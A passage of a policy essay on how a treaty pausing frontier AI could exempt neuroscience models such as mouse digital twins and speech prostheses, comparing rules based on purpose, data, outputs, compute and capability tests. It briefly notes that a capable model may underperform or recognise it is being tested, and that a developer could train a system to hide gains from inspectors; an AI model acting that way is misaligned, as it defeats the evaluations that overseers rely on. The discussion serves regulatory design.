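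Mixed datasets make this rule harder to write. Scher mentions a possible limit of 5 percent on computer code in a model's training data, to keep AI systems from automating AI research. A similar limit on text would be lax for neuroscience, because neural tokens are so plentiful and each one is worth so little. A developer with OmniMouse's 150 billion neural tokens could add almost 8 billion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a language model with about 400 million parameters, more than the shared part of the largest OmniMouse model has. If the rule counted only new training data, a developer could evade even a stricter limit by using a pretrained network.

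A rule on outputs would list what a model may produce, such as neural activity, running speed and pupil size. Inspectors could check compliance by reading the code and running the model. But a developer could easily evade the rule by passing the inspection and then attaching a different output layer. Training that layer would take little compute if the rest of the network already contained the forbidden ability.

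A compute ceiling is the easiest rule to verify, since chips are expensive physical objects that use a lot of power. Developers could try to evade it by splitting one training run into several or starting from a network someone else had already trained. A ceiling also doesn't distinguish a mouse twin from a language model, so it can limit how much compute exempt models use but can't determine which models are exempt.

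Finally, a regulator could exempt models that show no useful ability outside neuroscience. This rule comes closest to the purpose of a pause, but the test happens after the training that the regulator wants to control. A poor score is also hard to interpret, because a capable model may refuse a task or recognise that it is being tested. OmniMouse can't read questions, so testers would have to probe its internal activity, as *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* did with digital twins. They would need very different tasks, because the ones in that study were all visual.

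### The rules applied to six cases

The table applies each rule in a simple form. The data rule covers all data that any part of the model has learned from, while the compute rule counts only new training and caps it at the treaty's monitored threshold.

| Case | Purpose | Training data | Outputs | Compute | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse twin with ten times the data | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt |
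| Mouse twin with a pretrained video network | Exempt | Restricted | Exempt | Exempt | Unclear |
| Language model fine-tuned on fMRI | Exempt | Restricted | Restricted | Exempt | Restricted |
| Speech prosthesis containing a language model | Exempt | Restricted | Restricted | Exempt | Restricted |
| Cortical model controlling a simulated body | Exempt | Unclear | Exempt | Unclear | Unclear |
| General video model presented as neuroscience | Exempt | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

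Declared purpose can't be the main rule because it exempts everything, including the video model in disguise. The table also shows that each of the five rules gives the same result for the fine-tuned language model and the speech prosthesis. This is a problem because there is a good reason to treat them differently. Fine-tuning on brain scans aims to improve a general system, while the prosthesis uses one to help a patient speak.

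**Ten times the data.** A mouse twin trained on ten times as much data should be exempt. In OmniMouse, even the video encoder starts from random weights, so the model has no general ability carried over from other training. Only the compute rule could wrongly restrict it. One pass through the larger dataset would stay well below the ceiling, but about 50 passes would reach it, or about five if the network were also ten times larger.

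**A pretrained video network.** TRIBE v2 already uses a pretrained video network to predict human brain scans. If a mouse twin used a frozen one, it would rely on that network's ability to recognise objects and movement without improving it. Restricting the twin because of the films another developer used to train the network years earlier would achieve little. But if the laboratory trained a new video network for its twin, that training should count like any other.

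Brain-tuning, or fine-tuning a language model on fMRI data, changes the weights of a model that is already general, so it should stay under whatever rules the moratorium sets for further training of language models.

**A speech prosthesis** turns the brain activity of someone who can't speak intelligibly into text. In *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network called BIT on 367 hours of recordings, about 98 from people and 269 from monkeys. They then joined it to a small language model that had also learned to process audio. On one person's attempted speech, the best version got about one word in ten wrong, compared with one in four for the previous system of this type.

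*MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that gets 6.9 percent of words wrong for the same person and 3.6 percent for another on the main test set. The system uses the text decoder of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a speech-recognition model, and keeps the decoder's weights frozen. Small sets of added parameters, called adapters, give the decoder three roles. One version takes in features of the neural activity, another takes in estimates of the speech sounds, and the third combines their outputs with the neural features to write the sentence. The team trained the system on about 17,000 sentences. Even with a generous 1,000 tokens per sentence, training the language part would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the monitored threshold.

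A prosthesis like this contains a fairly general model, but that model already existed, so the moratorium didn't need to prevent its creation. The useful test is whether the finished system is more capable outside speech decoding than the model its developers started with.

**A simulated body.** A network fitted to cortical recordings could control a virtual mouse and learn from rewards. Its outputs would be movements, which count as behaviour, and its training data would include both recordings and its own experience in the simulation. People who want to protect emulation research would have the strongest reason to allow this model, but it would also be the most likely of the six to acquire an animal's general ability to learn. No wording can settle in advance whether to allow it, but a rule could permit experiments with listed tasks and require a review before a laboratory trained the model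 on an open-ended range of tasks.

**A video model presented as a neural model.** A company could train a model on a million hours of ordinary film, add a layer that predicts the activity of a few mouse neurons, and call the film a stimulus set. A regulator could prevent this by counting film as a stimulus only if an animal or person watched it while researchers recorded the brain. Under that rule, if 100 mice each watched a different two hours of film a day, getting through a million hours would take almost 14 years.

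For text, the same definition would work better than a percentage limit, because the slow pace of recording that holds back neuroscience would also make the exemption hard to abuse. A person in a scanner might read 20,000 tokens an hour, so collecting 8 billion tokens with matching scans would take about 400,000 hours. The Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to record 14,000 hours.

### A combined rule

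No treaty draft contains a rule that handles all six cases, but parts of the five rules can be combined. The combined rule would exempt a model from the training limits if its parts started from random weights or from another exempt model, if it was trained only on brain recordings and the stimuli and behaviour recorded with them, and if it output only neural activity or listed measurements. OmniMouse and most movement decoders would qualify. Laboratories would have to register any run above the monitored threshold but wouldn't need approval to start it.

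A second provision would cover hybrids. A model could include a general network that existed before the moratorium if that network stayed frozen apart from small adapters and the finished system did no better on general tests than the original network. This would allow MAS-BIT and the mouse twin with a frozen video network. It would exclude brain-tuning that improved a language model, even if the developer used adapters.

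Comparing a hybrid with its starting point is easier than finding the limit of its abilities, because the testers have a known model to measure against. A developer could still train the hybrid to hide an improvement, so inspectors would also check the training data and code. Scher suggests that an AI system could review a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, which would protect unpublished work. Someone would have to make sure that the reviewing system was competent and hard to deceive.

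The exemption would not cover research on general training methods. A method that makes language models much cheaper to train has the same effect whether it comes from a neuroscience laboratory or an AI company, so the same restrictions should apply. Methods that help only with brain data, such as a way to match neurons between recording sessions, would remain exempt.

A model with a simulated body fits neither provision neatly, because it produces some of its own training data. Work on such models would require permission for a stated set of tasks, at least until researchers knew more about what the models learn.

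### What should trigger a review

The draft treaty already lets officials test models in the monitored range and use the results to revise its limits. It also requires a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues admit this may be too slow. Most of the scaling measurements on single neurons appeared in 2025 and 2026, so a lot could change between conferences. A better arrangement would also hold reviews when researchers report particular results.

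One such result would be renewed gains from model size. Laboratories with large training runs could report how two networks, one ten times the size of the other, perform on the same data. If the larger network accounted for substantially more of the predictable neural activity, officials would reconsider the compute ceiling. The result would mainly show that neuroscientists now had a reason to use more computing, so officials shouldn't treat it as evidence of danger.

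Transfer to non-neural tasks would be more worrying. To test for it, researchers could freeze a neural foundation model, train a small output layer to predict text or solve simple puzzles, and compare the result with two versions of the same network, one with random weights and one trained on the films without any neural recordings. The second control is needed because a model can learn to recognise objects from films alone. A slight advantage over both controls might mean only that training had left the weights in a convenient range. A large advantage that grew with the amount of neural data would be the first good evidence that these models were becoming general learners.

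Officials should also conduct a new review if a model in a simulated body learns unfamiliar tasks while its weights stay fixed, or if a learning rule taken from brain recordings makes ordinary AI systems much more capable. Critics of emulation research fear that partial emulations could lead to the second result, which could come from a model too small to fall under any compute rule.

All these results can have harmless explanations, so they should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban. Laboratories would also have an incentive not to look for these results. Making the tests a condition of the exemption for large models would help, though officials would still have to choose the tasks and repeat some of the tests themselves.

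### The costs to medicine and research

Keeping language models out of medical devices would harm patients. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder trained without an external language model on recordings from a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes paralysis. It got 23.8 percent of characters wrong. If errors were independent, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be correct. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably higher. The decoder also differs from MAS-BIT in other ways. Still, text with that many errors would be hard to use in conversation.

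*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes how much these systems depend on language models. In a contest to decode attempted speech, the organisers attributed the strongest gains to combining several decoders and using a language model to choose among candidate sentences. Older systems rely partly on tables of common word sequences, which no moratorium would need to restrict. But these tables can need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the most accurate of these systems also use a neural language model.

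The combined rule would avoid most of this harm by letting developers use existing language models. Zhang and colleagues found that small audio-trained models markedly improved BIT's decoding, so patients don't seem to need frontier systems. *BrainWhisperer* (2026), which adapts an existing speech recogniser to neural recordings, can produce text in under a tenth of a second with minimal hardware. Patients would still lose any improvements that future language models could have brought. That loss might be small for the two people in the MAS-BIT tests and larger for patients with noisier recordings, whose decoders must guess more from context.

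Researchers would mainly face delays and paperwork. They would have to keep raw recordings for inspection and train control networks that they might not otherwise need. They would also need approval to train a large new language or video network for modeling human brains. Some might avoid permitted work that looked too much like restricted research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, and they would probably deter some neuroscientists too. Officials could reduce this deterrent by giving a binding answer before recording begins, because few laboratories will spend years collecting data they might later be forbidden to train on.
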